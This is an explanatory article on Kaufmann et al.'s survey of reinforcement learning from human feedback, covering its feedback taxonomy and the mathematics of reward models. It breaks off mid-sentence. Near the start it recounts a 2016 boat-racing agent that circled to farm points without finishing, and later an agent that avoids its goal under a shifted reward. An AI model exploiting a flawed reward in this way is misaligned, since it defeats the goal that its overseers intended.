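# Kaufmann et al.'s Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

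## What the survey covers and what it counts as RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems in which people's judgments of behavior define the goal, instead of a formula written by a programmer. Most people know it from ChatGPT and other chatbots built on large language models, but it predates them, and much of the early work concerned simulated robots and similar control problems. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) took the perspective of that earlier work and treated RLHF as a general method for giving a learning agent its objective. When the survey first came out, Timo Kaufmann, Viktor Bengs and Eyke Hüllermeier worked at LMU Munich, and Paul Weng worked at Duke Kunshan University in China.

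The survey has three versions. The first appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 22 December 2023, and a revision replaced it on 30 April 2024. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* then published the survey as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2025) and gave it a Survey Certification, a label for surveys that its editors consider especially thorough or insightful. The emphasis shifted slightly between versions. The 2024 text treats language models as "only one specific application area" and has no chapter on them. The journal abstract, reproduced in LMU Munich's repository (2025), lists a dedicated section on language models, though control and robotics still get the fullest coverage.

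### Replacing the hand-written reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state s, takes an action a, moves to a new state and receives a number, the reward R(s, a). The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. A run of states and actions is a trajectory, τ, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

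Here H is the number of steps, and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, can make later rewards count for less. An RL algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return, without checking whether the reward function captures what anyone wanted.

Somebody has to write the reward function R, which is hard outside of games with a score. It is difficult to decide, for example, what number a household robot should receive for tidying a kitchen without getting in the way, or how a car in city traffic should trade speed against a cyclist's comfort. An almost-right reward is also dangerous, because the agent tends to exploit whatever the reward gets wrong. In a well-known OpenAI example from 2016, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

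RLHF drops the assumption that R is available and assumes only that someone can answer questions about behavior. The generic algorithm in the 2024 text runs roughly like this:

1. The agent starts out acting at random, and the system stores the resulting trajectories.
2. The system picks queries from that store. A query is usually a pair of segments (stretches of trajectories), which a person might see as two short video clips.
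3. A labeler answers, for instance by choosing the better clip. The answer, or label, joins a growing dataset.
4. The system fits a reward model to the dataset. This is a function, typically a neural network or several of them, that predicts how much reward each step deserves, in such a way that its totals agree with the labels so far.
5. An ordinary RL algorithm trains the policy to earn more of the predicted reward, and the agent's new trajectories go into the store.
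6. The process returns to step 2, with queries that now come from a more competent agent.

The reward model, rather than the person, assigns the reward at each step. It can score any amount of behavior that nobody has looked at, which keeps the human effort manageable. Repeating the queries also matters, because a reward model trained only on the behavior of an untrained agent has little relevant data for scoring the agent once it starts to act sensibly. Later rounds of queries provide that data.

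Because the reward model changes as new labels arrive, the same action may earn the agent a different predicted reward after the next round of labels. Kaufmann et al. suggest learning rates that do not shrink to zero as one way to keep the policy able to adjust. Much of the survey is organized around two further difficulties: working out what a given answer reveals about the reward, and choosing informative questions so that the labeler's time is not wasted. The main chapters follow the RLHF loop from feedback to label collection, reward model training and policy learning, and then cover theory, applications and benchmarks.

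### From preference-based RL to RLHF

Before 2011, researchers had experimented with having people give an agent numerical rewards directly. The line of work that Kaufmann and colleagues follow began that year, when Riad Akrour and colleagues, and separately Weiwei Cheng and colleagues, introduced preference-based RL (PbRL). Cheng's group included Hüllermeier, a coauthor of the survey, so the survey partly covers his own work. PbRL asks people for qualitative judgments, such as which of two behaviors is better or which of two actions suits a given state, because people find these easier to give than consistent scores.

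The name RLHF appeared roughly a decade after preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), in language-model papers from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2021 and 2022, and at first it meant much the same thing. The paper now routinely cited as the start of RLHF, published by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017, uses the phrase "human preferences" in its title. Usage has never quite settled. Some writers reserve PbRL for methods that learn a policy directly from preferences, without a reward model, while others also use it for methods that learn a reward.

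Kaufmann et al. treat RLHF as a broader category than preference-based RL (PbRL), and their table lists ten types of feedback. PbRL covers four of them, all relative: comparisons of two trajectories, rankings of several, preferences between states and preferences between actions. RLHF adds six more. Two are judgments of a single behavior, either good-or-bad or a numerical score, which some researchers had classed as "semi-supervised RL". The other four are corrections, advice about which action to take, implicit signals that a person gives off without meaning to instruct anyone, and natural language. By this definition, a robot that updates its objective because someone pushed its arm aside is doing RLHF, although nobody compared anything. Kaufmann et al. present this as their reading of how the field mostly uses the terms, which seems the right level of confidence, since no experiment could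 settle a question of terminology.

Kaufmann et al. call their 2024 survey the "canonical continuation" of Christian Wirth and colleagues' 2017 survey of preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL). Wirth's group concentrated on binary preferences between trajectories and mostly on methods that learn a policy without deriving a reward function. Kaufmann's group covers more types of feedback but focuses on reward modeling, which they judged had become the dominant approach since then.

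### Four criteria and what they leave out

Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF broadly, as a variant of RL "that learns from human feedback instead of relying on an engineered reward function". They select papers much more strictly, using four criteria set out in the 2024 text.

To count as RLHF in the survey, a method should learn a reward model, which excludes approaches that learn a policy directly from feedback. Kaufmann et al. give practical reasons for this. When reward learning is a separate step, it is ordinary supervised learning, so researchers can use standard tools and test the reward model in isolation before training an agent on it. The agent can also train on unlabeled experience, because the reward model supplies the missing rewards. They add that direct approaches were little used until recently.

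In the 2024 survey's definition of RLHF, human feedback should be the only source of the objective. Plenty of research instead uses people to speed up learning by adding hints to an existing reward function. The survey excludes this "assisted RL", which Adam Bignold and colleagues reviewed in 2021, because the outside information helps the agent with a task but does not define the task.

Feedback should be interactive and online, arriving during training and responding to what the agent does. This excludes pure imitation learning, in which an agent copies a person, and pure inverse RL, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. The survey still includes methods that start from demonstrations and then refine the reward interactively. The argument against relying on demonstrations alone is fairly strong, since many different reward functions can explain the same demonstration and someone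 has to be able to perform the task well in the first place. People also do not always act as they would want a machine to act; a driver may well prefer an autonomous car to be more cautious than he is. Judging behavior is easier for people than demonstrating it, and a system that can choose its own questions can focus on what is still unclear.

Finally, the process should be scalable and asynchronous. The agent must not stall while it waits for an answer, and the person must not have to be present throughout. This excludes setups in which a trainer watches live and reacts to every action. Kaufmann et al. consider this criterion key to making the approach practical, which seems right given the cost of human time.

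A date applies too. The survey concentrates on work after 2017, because Wirth's covers the earlier years.

### Where the criteria and the definition part ways

Direct policy optimization trains a policy on preference data without first fitting a separate reward model. It clearly fits the definition of RLHF, because human judgments define the goal instead of a reward written by an engineer, but it fails the reward-model criterion. Offline reward learning fits a reward model once to a fixed set of comparisons, then trains the agent on it. The agent's objective still comes entirely from people, but the online criterion excludes this method because nobody answers new queries.

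Language models fit the survey's definition of RLHF awkwardly. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect preference data and train a reward model on it, and finally optimize the language model against that reward model. This pipeline runs through its steps once, whereas the survey's algorithm is a loop. The survey acknowledges that language-model fine-tuning generally does not refine the reward model iteratively. Exceptions include Anthropic in 2022 and Meta with Llama 2 in 2023, which both gathered fresh comparisons on newer models and updated their reward models in rounds. Still, a strict reading of the online criterion would exclude much of the work that made RLHF famous, which the survey includes.

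The criteria are best read as describing the survey's focus rather than setting a strict boundary on what counts as RLHF. Kaufmann et al. acknowledge that RLHF can be done without reward learning, but they do not focus on it. A method's absence from the survey is therefore no evidence that it falls outside RLHF.

The reasons for the criteria have also held up unevenly. A separate reward model is still convenient to inspect and can still score unlabeled behavior. The remark that direct methods are rarely used has held up much less well, because they spread quickly in language-model work from 2023 on. Policy learning without a reward function, which Wirth's 2017 survey covered, seemed to be losing out when work on Kaufmann's survey began. By the time the journal version appeared, a related approach was in everyday use.

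### A review without a search procedure

The 2024 text gives criteria for including papers, but not the databases or search terms used to find them, or the number screened and rejected. Other reviews in the area report some of this. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reports drawing on 95 papers, mainly from the ACL (computational linguistics) and arXiv repositories. A November 2025 preprint by Boukhers, on RL for fine-tuning language models, covers 230 publications and poses three explicit research questions. When a review describes its sample, readers can allow for gaps, such as the robotics research that a search centered on computational linguistics is likely to miss.

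A review of this type can establish that a method exists, explain how it works and show how the parts of a field fit together, which is most of what Kaufmann's group set out to do. It can't establish how common anything is. In the 2024 text, the group states that most work models the labeler as having an underlying utility function, and that reward modeling has become dominant since 2017. Both claims were probably right at the time, and the judgment of four specialists is decent evidence. But they selected papers partly for having a reward model, so the length of their bibliography isn't evidence that reward modeling is dominant. Where the survey covers a topic only briefly, there may be little research on it, or the group may have read little of that research.

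### Compared with other surveys

A table in the 2024 text rates the survey and seven earlier reviews and review-like articles on five aspects: feedback beyond comparisons, label collection, reward model training, theory, and applications and benchmarks. Only the survey gets full marks on all five, but the aspects roughly match its own chapters, which makes this less impressive. A table with columns for governance or direct policy learning would have given different results.

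Kaufmann et al.'s comparison of surveys marks *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) as covering feedback types and reward modeling, partly covering applications, and not covering label collection or theory. But *Open Problems* has a different aim. It catalogues the flaws of RLHF, reviews techniques to improve or complement it, and proposes standards for auditing RLHF systems and disclosing how developers trained them. Kaufmann et al. recommend it as further reading for people who already know the basics. That is fair, but someone deciding how far to trust a system trained with RLHF might do better to read *Open Problems* first.

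*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), which ACM Computing Surveys published in September 2025, deals only with language models, but within that application it is more inclusive than Kaufmann's survey. It covers non-human as well as human feedback, and has a section on alternatives that use no RL or no reward model, which Kaufmann's survey gives little attention to because of its reward-model criterion. It analyzes RLHF using an "oracular reward", an ideal reward that serves as the theoretical standard for judging actual reward models. *RLHF Deciphered* is more useful for comparing ways to train a chatbot, and Kaufmann's survey is more useful for robots and control.

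## How the survey classifies human feedback

Kaufmann and colleagues use "feedback type" for any kind of interaction in which a person conveys something about their preferences. A robot can receive types of feedback that a chatbot seldom does, such as a push on the arm or a hand on the stop button. Their 2024 text describes feedback types by six attributes and sorts them into eleven classes. These classes don't match the ten types in the survey's definition of RLHF. For instance, comparisons and rankings form one class, and action advice has no class of its own.

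### Six attributes

*Arity* is the number of behaviors that one judgment covers. Unary feedback covers one behavior, binary feedback covers two, and n-ary feedback, such as a ranking, can cover more. Unary feedback suits detailed comments, but the labeler has no other behavior to compare against and must apply their own standard consistently across judgments. Binary feedback provides a comparison, but the judgment is only relative to the two behaviors shown. Rankings convey more information per answer but take more mental effort.

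*Involvement* is the person's part in producing the behavior. People can observe it, generate it themselves, or share control with the agent, which Kaufmann et al. call co-generation. Observing takes the least effort, co-generation takes more, and generating a full demonstration takes the most, but generating behavior usually conveys more information than observing it.

*Granularity* is the length of behavior being judged, which can be a whole episode, a segment or a single step. A long stretch gives the labeler context and covers a lot of behavior with one answer, but it also creates a credit assignment problem, the problem of working out which moments led to the judgment. Labels on single steps mostly avoid this problem but are tedious to provide. In 2021, Lin Guan and colleagues compromised by asking about single steps but grouping the questions by episode so that labelers had some context.

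*Abstraction* separates judgments of raw behavior (instances) from judgments of its properties (features), such as how close a robot's hand comes to a vase. A system can learn more easily from feature-level answers, but somebody has to find useful features first, and people may find it harder to judge an abstract property than a video clip. Abstraction describes what the person sees, which may differ from the reward model's inputs.

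*Explicitness* is whether a person gives feedback deliberately (explicit) or as a side effect of doing something else (implicit). Explicit feedback is easier to learn from, but implicit feedback is often much more plentiful and may reveal finer preferences.

*Intent* has four values. A person can evaluate behavior, instruct the agent, describe the task, or pursue their own goal, which Kaufmann et al. call literal intent. The distinction between teaching and literal intent comes from Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, who argued in 2020 that people may act differently when they are trying to teach. Someone teaching a robot to avoid a vase might exaggerate the detour. But Milli and Dragan also found that a system can sometimes infer the reward better by assuming literal intent even when the person is teaching.

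### Eleven classes

Seven classes of feedback are primary: a developer can train a reward model from any one of them. Two are supplementary and accompany a primary class. Two more help the system learn a representation (a useful set of features) before it learns the reward. Any attribute missing from a row of the table can vary within that class.

| Class | Group | What the person does | Attributes the class fixes |
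|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | Primary | Judges one behavior, often as good or bad | Observed, unary, evaluative, explicit |
| Comparisons | Primary | Picks the better of two behaviors or ranks several | Observed, two or more, evaluative, explicit |
| Inter-temporal feedback | Primary | Marks progress and setbacks within one recording | Segment, observed, unary, evaluative, explicit |
| Proxy rewards | Primary | Gives or adjusts a partial reward function | Episode, observed, feature, descriptive, explicit |
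| Social behavior | Primary | Reacts with the face or gestures | Segment, observed, unary, instance, literal, implicit |
| Improvements | Primary | Corrects behavior during or after the run | Episode, co-generated, unary, instance |
| Natural language | Primary | Comments in words | Observed, unary, descriptive, explicit |
| Emergency stops | Supplementary | Halts the agent | Episode, observed, unary, instance, literal, implicit |
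| Importance labels | Supplementary | Marks which parts of an observation matter | Observed, descriptive, explicit |
| Feature traces | Representation | Demonstrates a steady rise or fall in one feature | Segment, active, unary, instance, descriptive, explicit |
| Similarity queries | Representation | Decides which of two behaviors is more like a third | Observed, ternary, descriptive, explicit |

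Kaufmann et al. leave demonstrations out of their classification because they don't meet the survey's requirement that feedback be online. They instead treat demonstrations as "initializations", along with examples of goal states and inferences from how people have already arranged a room.

### A robot carrying a cup

Suppose a household robot carries a full cup of coffee to a desk, and its usual path takes the cup over an open laptop. The owner wants the robot to go around the laptop.

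In critique, a user watches a recording of a robot carrying coffee to her desk and marks it as bad. Her mark doesn't show whether the problem was the laptop in the cup's path, the robot's speed or the tilt of the cup. In a comparison, she watches one recording of the cup passing over the laptop and one of it going around, and picks the second. If the coffee arrives safely in both, her choice shows nothing about the value of delivering it. With inter-temporal feedback, she can draw a curve that rises as the robot nears the desk and dips while the cup is above the laptop, which also shows when the problem occurred.

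She could instead push the arm aside as it moves, which the survey classifies as an improvement. A push happens at one moment, so the system needs a rule for turning it into a preference about whole paths. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes one such rule. The system spreads the displacement smoothly along the path, keeps the start and end fixed, and treats the result as her choice among all the paths that a push could have produced.

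Natural language can cover situations that have not come up yet. "Keep drinks away from electronics" applies to the television too, if the system can work out which behaviors fit the instruction. Finally, she can hit the emergency stop when the cup starts to tip. This prevents the spill, but as feedback it shows only that stopping seemed better to her than continuing.

### Why four classes need help

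Feature traces identify something that may matter, but not whether it is good or bad. For example, the owner might guide the arm steadily away from the laptop so that the system learns to measure the distance between them. The movement doesn't show whether she wants that distance to be large or small. Andreea Bobu and colleagues, who proposed feature traces in 2022, used people's interventions to learn the reward itself.

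Similarity queries also don't reveal preferences. The owner can say that two spills are alike and that two clean deliveries are alike, but those answers don't show which pair the owner likes. Importance labels must also be paired with a judgment, and Guan's group combined them with comparisons. If a labeler marks the laptop as important and ignores the wallpaper, changing the wallpaper should not change her preference, so the system can make extra training examples from a comparison she has already answered.

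Emergency stops, by contrast, do express a preference. Jeon and colleagues interpret a stop as a preference for a trajectory in which the robot stays still from that moment on over the one it was about to complete. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) uses a finer-grained version, in which the person sees the planned trajectory and chooses when to end it. Kaufmann and colleagues call stops supplementary because they are infrequent and convey little information.

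*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) supports ranking stops below comparisons. It proves that comparisons leave strictly fewer reward functions possible than stops do when rewards are weighted sums of features. A stop compares the beginning of a trajectory with the whole trajectory, so it can only constrain the weights of features that occur there, while comparisons can bring in features from other trajectories. Stops can still be useful on their own. Gregory Kahn and colleagues, whom Kaufmann et al. cite, showed in 2021 that a robot can learn to navigate from such feedback. The "supplementary" label is therefore a rule of thumb for stops, though the other three classes do lack any information about which behavior is better.

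### Why comparisons dominate

The main alternative to a comparison is a rating, and people find it hard to rate consistently. Someone who has just watched the robot spill ten cups may give a wobbly delivery seven out of ten. A month later, after many clean deliveries, they might give a similar one a three. They are implicitly judging each delivery against the agent's usual performance, which changes as the agent improves. A comparison shows them an explicit baseline that the system can control. Kaufmann and colleagues also cite evidence that comparisons reduce bias, inconsistency and subjectivity, and that they are easier than ratings even when an AI model supplies the feedback.

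Comparisons can also accommodate pairs with no clear winner. Many systems let labelers call two behaviors equally good, which counts as a fifty-fifty preference in the reward model. Some add an "incomparable" option and discard those pairs. In 2023, Mudit Verma and colleagues left out the "equal" option because they considered true ties too rare to matter much.

But a choice between two clips conveys at most one bit of information, however long the clips are. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world containing a rug and a goal. Their example comparison rules out rewards that favor walking on the rug but gives no information about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration in the same world also rules out rewards that make the goal bad. When labels leave many rewards possible, the reward model can attribute reward to the wrong feature. Comparisons are also hard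 to make when episodes start in different situations or involve different tasks.

One remedy is to ask labelers to rank several behaviors at once. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons, and Amanda Askell and colleagues found in 2021 that ranking performed better than binary choices. In language tasks, labelers often spend much of their time reading the context, so showing them more options yields more comparisons per reading. It also matters which options they see. In 2015, Ashesh Jain and colleagues compared three ways of re-ranking a robot's proposed trajectories. Picking the best of the top five was about as informative as picking the first one that beat the robot's top choice, while picking the best from a random set was much less informative.

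In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues asked people to sketch a robot arm's progress as a curve from 0 to 1 while scrubbing through a video of it. A curve in the marked zone at the top meant that the robot had achieved the goal. One annotator could label hundreds of frames a minute. The group trained a reward model on these curves and used it to score a much larger archive of robot recordings, including some from other tasks. A robot could then learn a new task, such as stacking blocks, from stored data. When an agent found behavior that the reward model wrongly scored as good, annotators sketched rewards for some of those episodes and the group retrained the model. This typically took two or three rounds per task.

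Annotators agreed well on which moments of an episode were better than others, but often disagreed on the overall scale. Although the sketches look like ratings, Cabi and colleagues therefore did not treat them as ratings and ignored most of the exact heights in training. If one frame's sketched value exceeded another's by more than 0.2, the reward model had to score the first at least 0.1 higher. A separate rule kept the scores of successful frames above one threshold and those of unsuccessful frames below another.

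An episode lasted up to 200 steps, so a single sketch could order as many as 19,900 pairs of frames. Those pairs overlap heavily, and many fall within the 0.2 margin, but one pass through a 20-second video still yields a lot of comparative data. Most of what the reward model learned from was still comparative, just much faster to collect, so the success of sketching is a weaker argument against comparisons than it first appears.

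Sketching only works where people can tell how far along a task is. Cabi et al. say it is poorly suited to walking, which repeats in cycles, and to tasks where variable speed matters. A related method lets people mark moments of progress or regress instead of drawing a curve. Josh Abramson and colleagues, who invented it, warned in 2022 that labelers may focus on short-term actions, which are easy to judge, and neglect the agent's long-term progress.

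### Choosing a type

No type of feedback is best for every task. Jain's group also compared re-ranking, where the user only chooses among the robot's proposals, with slight corrections to a trajectory. Kaufmann et al. report that people usually preferred re-ranking when the robot had a large action space and corrections when the task was complex. A plausible explanation is that an arm with many joints is awkward to correct by hand, while in a complex task none of the robot's proposals may be good enough to pick.

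Theodore Sumers and colleagues studied teaching agents with words. They compared instructions, such as "take the cup around the left side of the table", with descriptions, such as "hot drinks damage electronics". Instructions tended to work better when the agent had little autonomy, and descriptions when it had a lot. Similarly, in another of their studies, instructions were more efficient over short horizons and descriptions over longer ones. This makes sense because an instruction covers only the next few moves, while a description remains useful when the agent has to plan for itself. In a third study, language taught complex concepts more effectively than demonstrations did.

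Kaufmann et al. report the direction of these results but not the number of participants or the size of the effects, so the results are reasonable starting points for a designer but not settled rules. There was also little evidence on how people experience different types of feedback. In *RLHF-Blender*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) cite only one existing study of several input channels, in which 20 people taught a robot in a simulated kitchen and a sorting task. The feedback improved the robot's performance, but some channels were less intuitive than others, and people became frustrated when the robot ignored them.

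A system can also choose the type of feedback as it goes, based on how reliable the labeler seems, or leave the choice to the user. Jeon et al. suggest treating the user's choice of type as further evidence about the reward.

### Combining types

Kaufmann et al. describe three ways to combine feedback, the most common of which uses two phases. In 2018, for example, Borja Ibarz and colleagues started from demonstrations and then refined the reward model with comparisons. The first phase can also teach a representation, as in Bobu's work with feature traces.

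Developers can also supplement a primary type of feedback with another, as Guan's group did with importance labels. This is attractive when the extra feedback takes almost no effort to collect. For example, people who see an accident coming will press a stop button anyway.

Finally, developers can combine several primary types of feedback. In 2020, Pallavi Koppol and colleagues mixed demanding, informative questions with easier ones to keep the mental load manageable. Shaunak Mehta and Dylan Losey combined demonstrations, comparisons and corrections, and let users choose which to give.

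### Where the scheme comes from and where it blurs

The six attributes derive from *RLHF-Blender*, Metz et al.'s software for collecting several kinds of feedback through one interface. They had already distinguished observed from generated behavior, single from relative judgments, instances from features, and explicit from implicit feedback, and had also classified feedback by granularity and intent. Kaufmann et al. turned the single-or-relative distinction into arity and added co-generation and literal intent. They then applied the attributes to eleven fairly concrete classes of feedback, whereas Metz et al. had used five broad ones: evaluative, comparative, corrective, demonstrative and descriptive.

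Jeon et al. supplied a way to interpret any feedback as a choice from a set of options. Under this interpretation, many differences between classes disappear. An improvement becomes a comparison between the robot's path and the person's, and a stop becomes a comparison between halting and continuing. The attributes add a description of what the person sees, what they have to do and how much effort it takes. This is useful for designing an interface, even if two classes lead to nearly the same calculation.

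The attributes distinguish the classes less well. In the survey's table, critique and natural language differ only in intent. Social behavior and emergency stops differ only in granularity, yet social behavior is primary and stops are supplementary. So a developer cannot determine from the attributes alone whether a kind of feedback is enough to train a reward model. The boundary between the two non-primary groups also seems to have been unsettled, since the 2024 text still contains a drafting note that proposes merging them.

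Some individual entries are debatable too:

- Kaufmann et al. call emergency stops an "active" type in their text but list them as observed in their table. Both descriptions make sense, because the person watches passively and then decides to act.
- The table classes improvements as unary, although the text concedes that they could count as binary comparisons.
- Natural language appears as descriptive, but people also use words to instruct and evaluate. "The second one was better" is a comparison, whatever medium it arrives in.
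- Social behavior appears as literal, meaning a by-product of pursuing a goal. A grimace at a spilled drink doesn't pursue anything.
- Social behavior also fits poorly among the primary classes. In the method that Kaufmann et al. cite, the system first learns what people's reactions mean by giving them a known goal, and afterwards still needs a person present throughout training.

A developer can still use the table to find feedback types that suit the people and equipment available, as Kaufmann et al. recommend. But the classification works better as a list of options than as a set of exclusive categories.

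### A rival with nine dimensions

In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) expanded their own scheme to nine dimensions after a keyword search that led to 141 papers. They describe Kaufmann et al.'s classification as more straightforward and less focused on human-computer interaction. That description is fair, although simplicity is not obviously a defect.

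The most useful addition is engagement, which is whether the person volunteers feedback or answers a request. This affects how a system should interpret silence. If a robot's owner can complain at any time and doesn't, her silence is some evidence that she approves, but it is uninformative if nobody gave her the chance to speak. Engagement also clears up the confusion over emergency stops, which are proactive feedback about observed behavior.

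Metz and colleagues also add the number of possible answers, from a yes-or-no choice to a continuous range, and a "meta" level for remarks about the feedback itself, such as a labeler's warning that she has poor eyesight. They ask whether a type of feedback is the only source of reward information in a given system, rather than dividing types into primary and supplementary. Ratings, for instance, can be used alone or with other feedback. This approach seems better for emergency stops, whose value depends on the task and on how many a system can collect.

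The larger framework's categories are also unclear in places. It defines explicit feedback as deliberate, as Kaufmann et al. do, but lists natural language as implicit because a system has to interpret the words before using them. A spoken complaint is therefore explicit under Kaufmann et al.'s scheme but implicit under the larger framework, so anyone combining results from both literatures needs to check which meaning applies.

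In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz and colleagues (2025) tested whether this variety is useful in practice. They generated six types of simulated feedback, trained reward models and agents on all six, and compared them with preference-only baselines in ten environments. They found that diverse feedback types can produce strong reward models. This is encouraging for the survey's broad view of feedback, but simulated labelers do not get tired or misunderstand an interface, so the experiments cannot show which types are worth a person's time.

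## The mathematics of learning a reward from feedback

To train a reward model on any type of feedback, a system needs a rule that connects a label to the reward behind it. The view of feedback as choice, from Jeon and colleagues, supplies one. Each option in the choice set C stands for one or more trajectories, and its value u is their expected return. The probability that a person chooses option c is

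$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, u(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, u(c'))}$$

The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person answers at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more reliably.

When a person compares two clips, the choice set is those two clips. When they give an instruction in language, the choice set contains every instruction they might have given, and each instruction corresponds to all the trajectories that obey it. The instructions they didn't give matter because people choose their words with the alternatives in mind. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

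Two standard arguments support the exponential form. In the first, a person perceives each option's value with some random error and picks whichever looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is exactly the exponential formula. In the second, Jeon et al. derive the formula as the rule that assumes the least about a person whose choices earn, on average, a reward within some fixed distance of the best.

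Near-duplicate options distort the formula's probabilities. If a robot can pass a desk on the left or the right and both routes are equally good, each has a probability of one half. Adding a second, almost identical left-hand route raises the total for the left to two thirds, although nobody's preferences have changed. Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed a model in 2020 that accounts for similarity between options, and Kaufmann and colleagues report that it captured human feedback better. The problem is more serious for demonstrations, where the options include countless similar paths, than for a choice between two clips.

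### From two options to a training loss

With only two trajectories to choose from, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(βR(τ₁)) gives the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)])}$$

If two trajectories have returns of 2 and 1, the person prefers the better one with probability 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.88 at β = 2.

To fit a reward model, the system looks for the parameters ψ that make the observed labels most probable. This is the same as minimizing the sum of the negative logarithms of their probabilities:

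$$L(\psi) = -\sum_{i} \log \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[R_\psi(\tau^i_{\text{win}}) - R_\psi(\tau^i_{\text{lose}})])}$$

If the model gives a trajectory a 0.73 probability of being preferred and the labeler picks it, that label adds 0.31 to the loss. If the labeler picks the other trajectory, the label adds 1.31 and changes the parameters more.

One careless answer can add a large loss. If the model's predicted returns for two clips differ by 10 and the labeler picks the clip with the lower return, the loss at β = 1 is about 10. Christiano et al. (2017) therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which reduces the loss from that answer to about 3.

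### What comparisons cannot reveal

Adding 10 to both returns in the example makes them 12 and 11, but the probability at β = 1 is still 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference between the returns, so the absolute level of the reward can't be learned from any number of comparisons. The scale is also ambiguous, because returns of 4 and 2 at β = 1 give the same probability as returns of 2 and 1 at β = 2.

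Often this is harmless, because adding 10 to the return of every trajectory doesn't change which is best. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is riskier. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is 2 points too high at every step, the agent gains 1 point per step and gets the highest return by never reaching the goal. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't distinguish these two rewards, because the extra points cancel. Many researchers make all episodes the same length, which avoids the problem.

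A labeler who never makes mistakes can reveal less than one who does. Knox et al. describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a perfect labeler who compares outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so her answers can't show whether to gamble. A labeler who follows the Bradley-Terry model at β = 1 would wrongly prefer safety to winning about once in 60,000 answers if the win is 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is 9. Her error rate could in principle show whether to gamble, but measuring it would take an impractical number of labels.

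### An emergency stop, and Bayesian updating

The two-option formula also applies to an emergency stop, which is a choice between halting and carrying on. Suppose that carrying on means moving a full cup over the owner's laptop, with a return of −2, and that halting has a return of 0. At β = 1, the owner presses the stop button with probability 0.88. If she is watching and doesn't press it, that is evidence that carrying on is acceptable.

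A system can keep a probability for each candidate reward instead of looking for the one that fits best. It updates these by Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's old probability by the probability of the label under that candidate, then rescaling. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the owner cares about the laptop, so that carrying on is worth −2, or that she doesn't, so that it is worth 1. The probability that she stops the robot is 0.88 if she cares and 0.27 if she doesn't. After one stop, the probability that she cares rises from 0.50 to 0.77, and after a second it is 0.91.

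The same multiplication combines different types of feedback, each with its own β, as long as the labels are independent given the reward. The result also shows how uncertain the system still is about the reward, which helps it choose its next question. But this calculation takes a lot of computation for large neural networks, so many systems instead train several reward models and use their disagreement as a rough measure of uncertainty.

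### How reliable is the labeler?

Many systems set β to 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) compared this default with a β estimated from simulated feedback on known rewards. They used small grid worlds where the reward depended on the color of each cell. When the simulated person was very unreliable, the estimated β led to much better learned rewards than the default, and they were about as good as those learned with the true β.

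Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options whose returns differ by 1. Under the true reward, that mistake has a probability of 0.27 if the system assumes β = 1, but only 0.007 if it assumes β = 5. With β = 5, the system would therefore treat the true reward as nearly impossible after a single mistake. If β is too low, the system learns more cautiously, but the true reward still fits a perfectly reliable person's answers as well as any other reward does.

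The most informative type of feedback also depends on β. A demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories, so it reveals a lot when the person is reliable but usually little when she acts almost at random. A comparison limits her to two options, which the system can choose to be informative. Ghosal and colleagues found comparisons more informative at low β and demonstrations more informative at high β. This complicates the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons, which had worked best in Jeon et al.'s experiments.

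Ghosal et al. also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Estimating β helped with demonstrations, and helped most when the system chose which type of feedback to request. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. They added slippery controls to make demonstrations hard, so the study shows that β can matter but not how much it matters in ordinary use.

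In practice, β is hard to separate from the scale of the reward, as the example with returns of 4 and 2 shows. Ghosal's group separated them by telling people which reward to pursue and watching how well they did. That works for colored squares, but it is hard to give someone a complete set of made-up values for a task like judging a household robot.

### Return or regret?

Knox et al. object to using a segment's return as its value. Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal and loses 1 point per step. One segment shows it taking two steps toward the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each half the time, but most people would surely prefer the first.

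They propose using regret, which measures how much worse the actions in a segment are than the best available ones:

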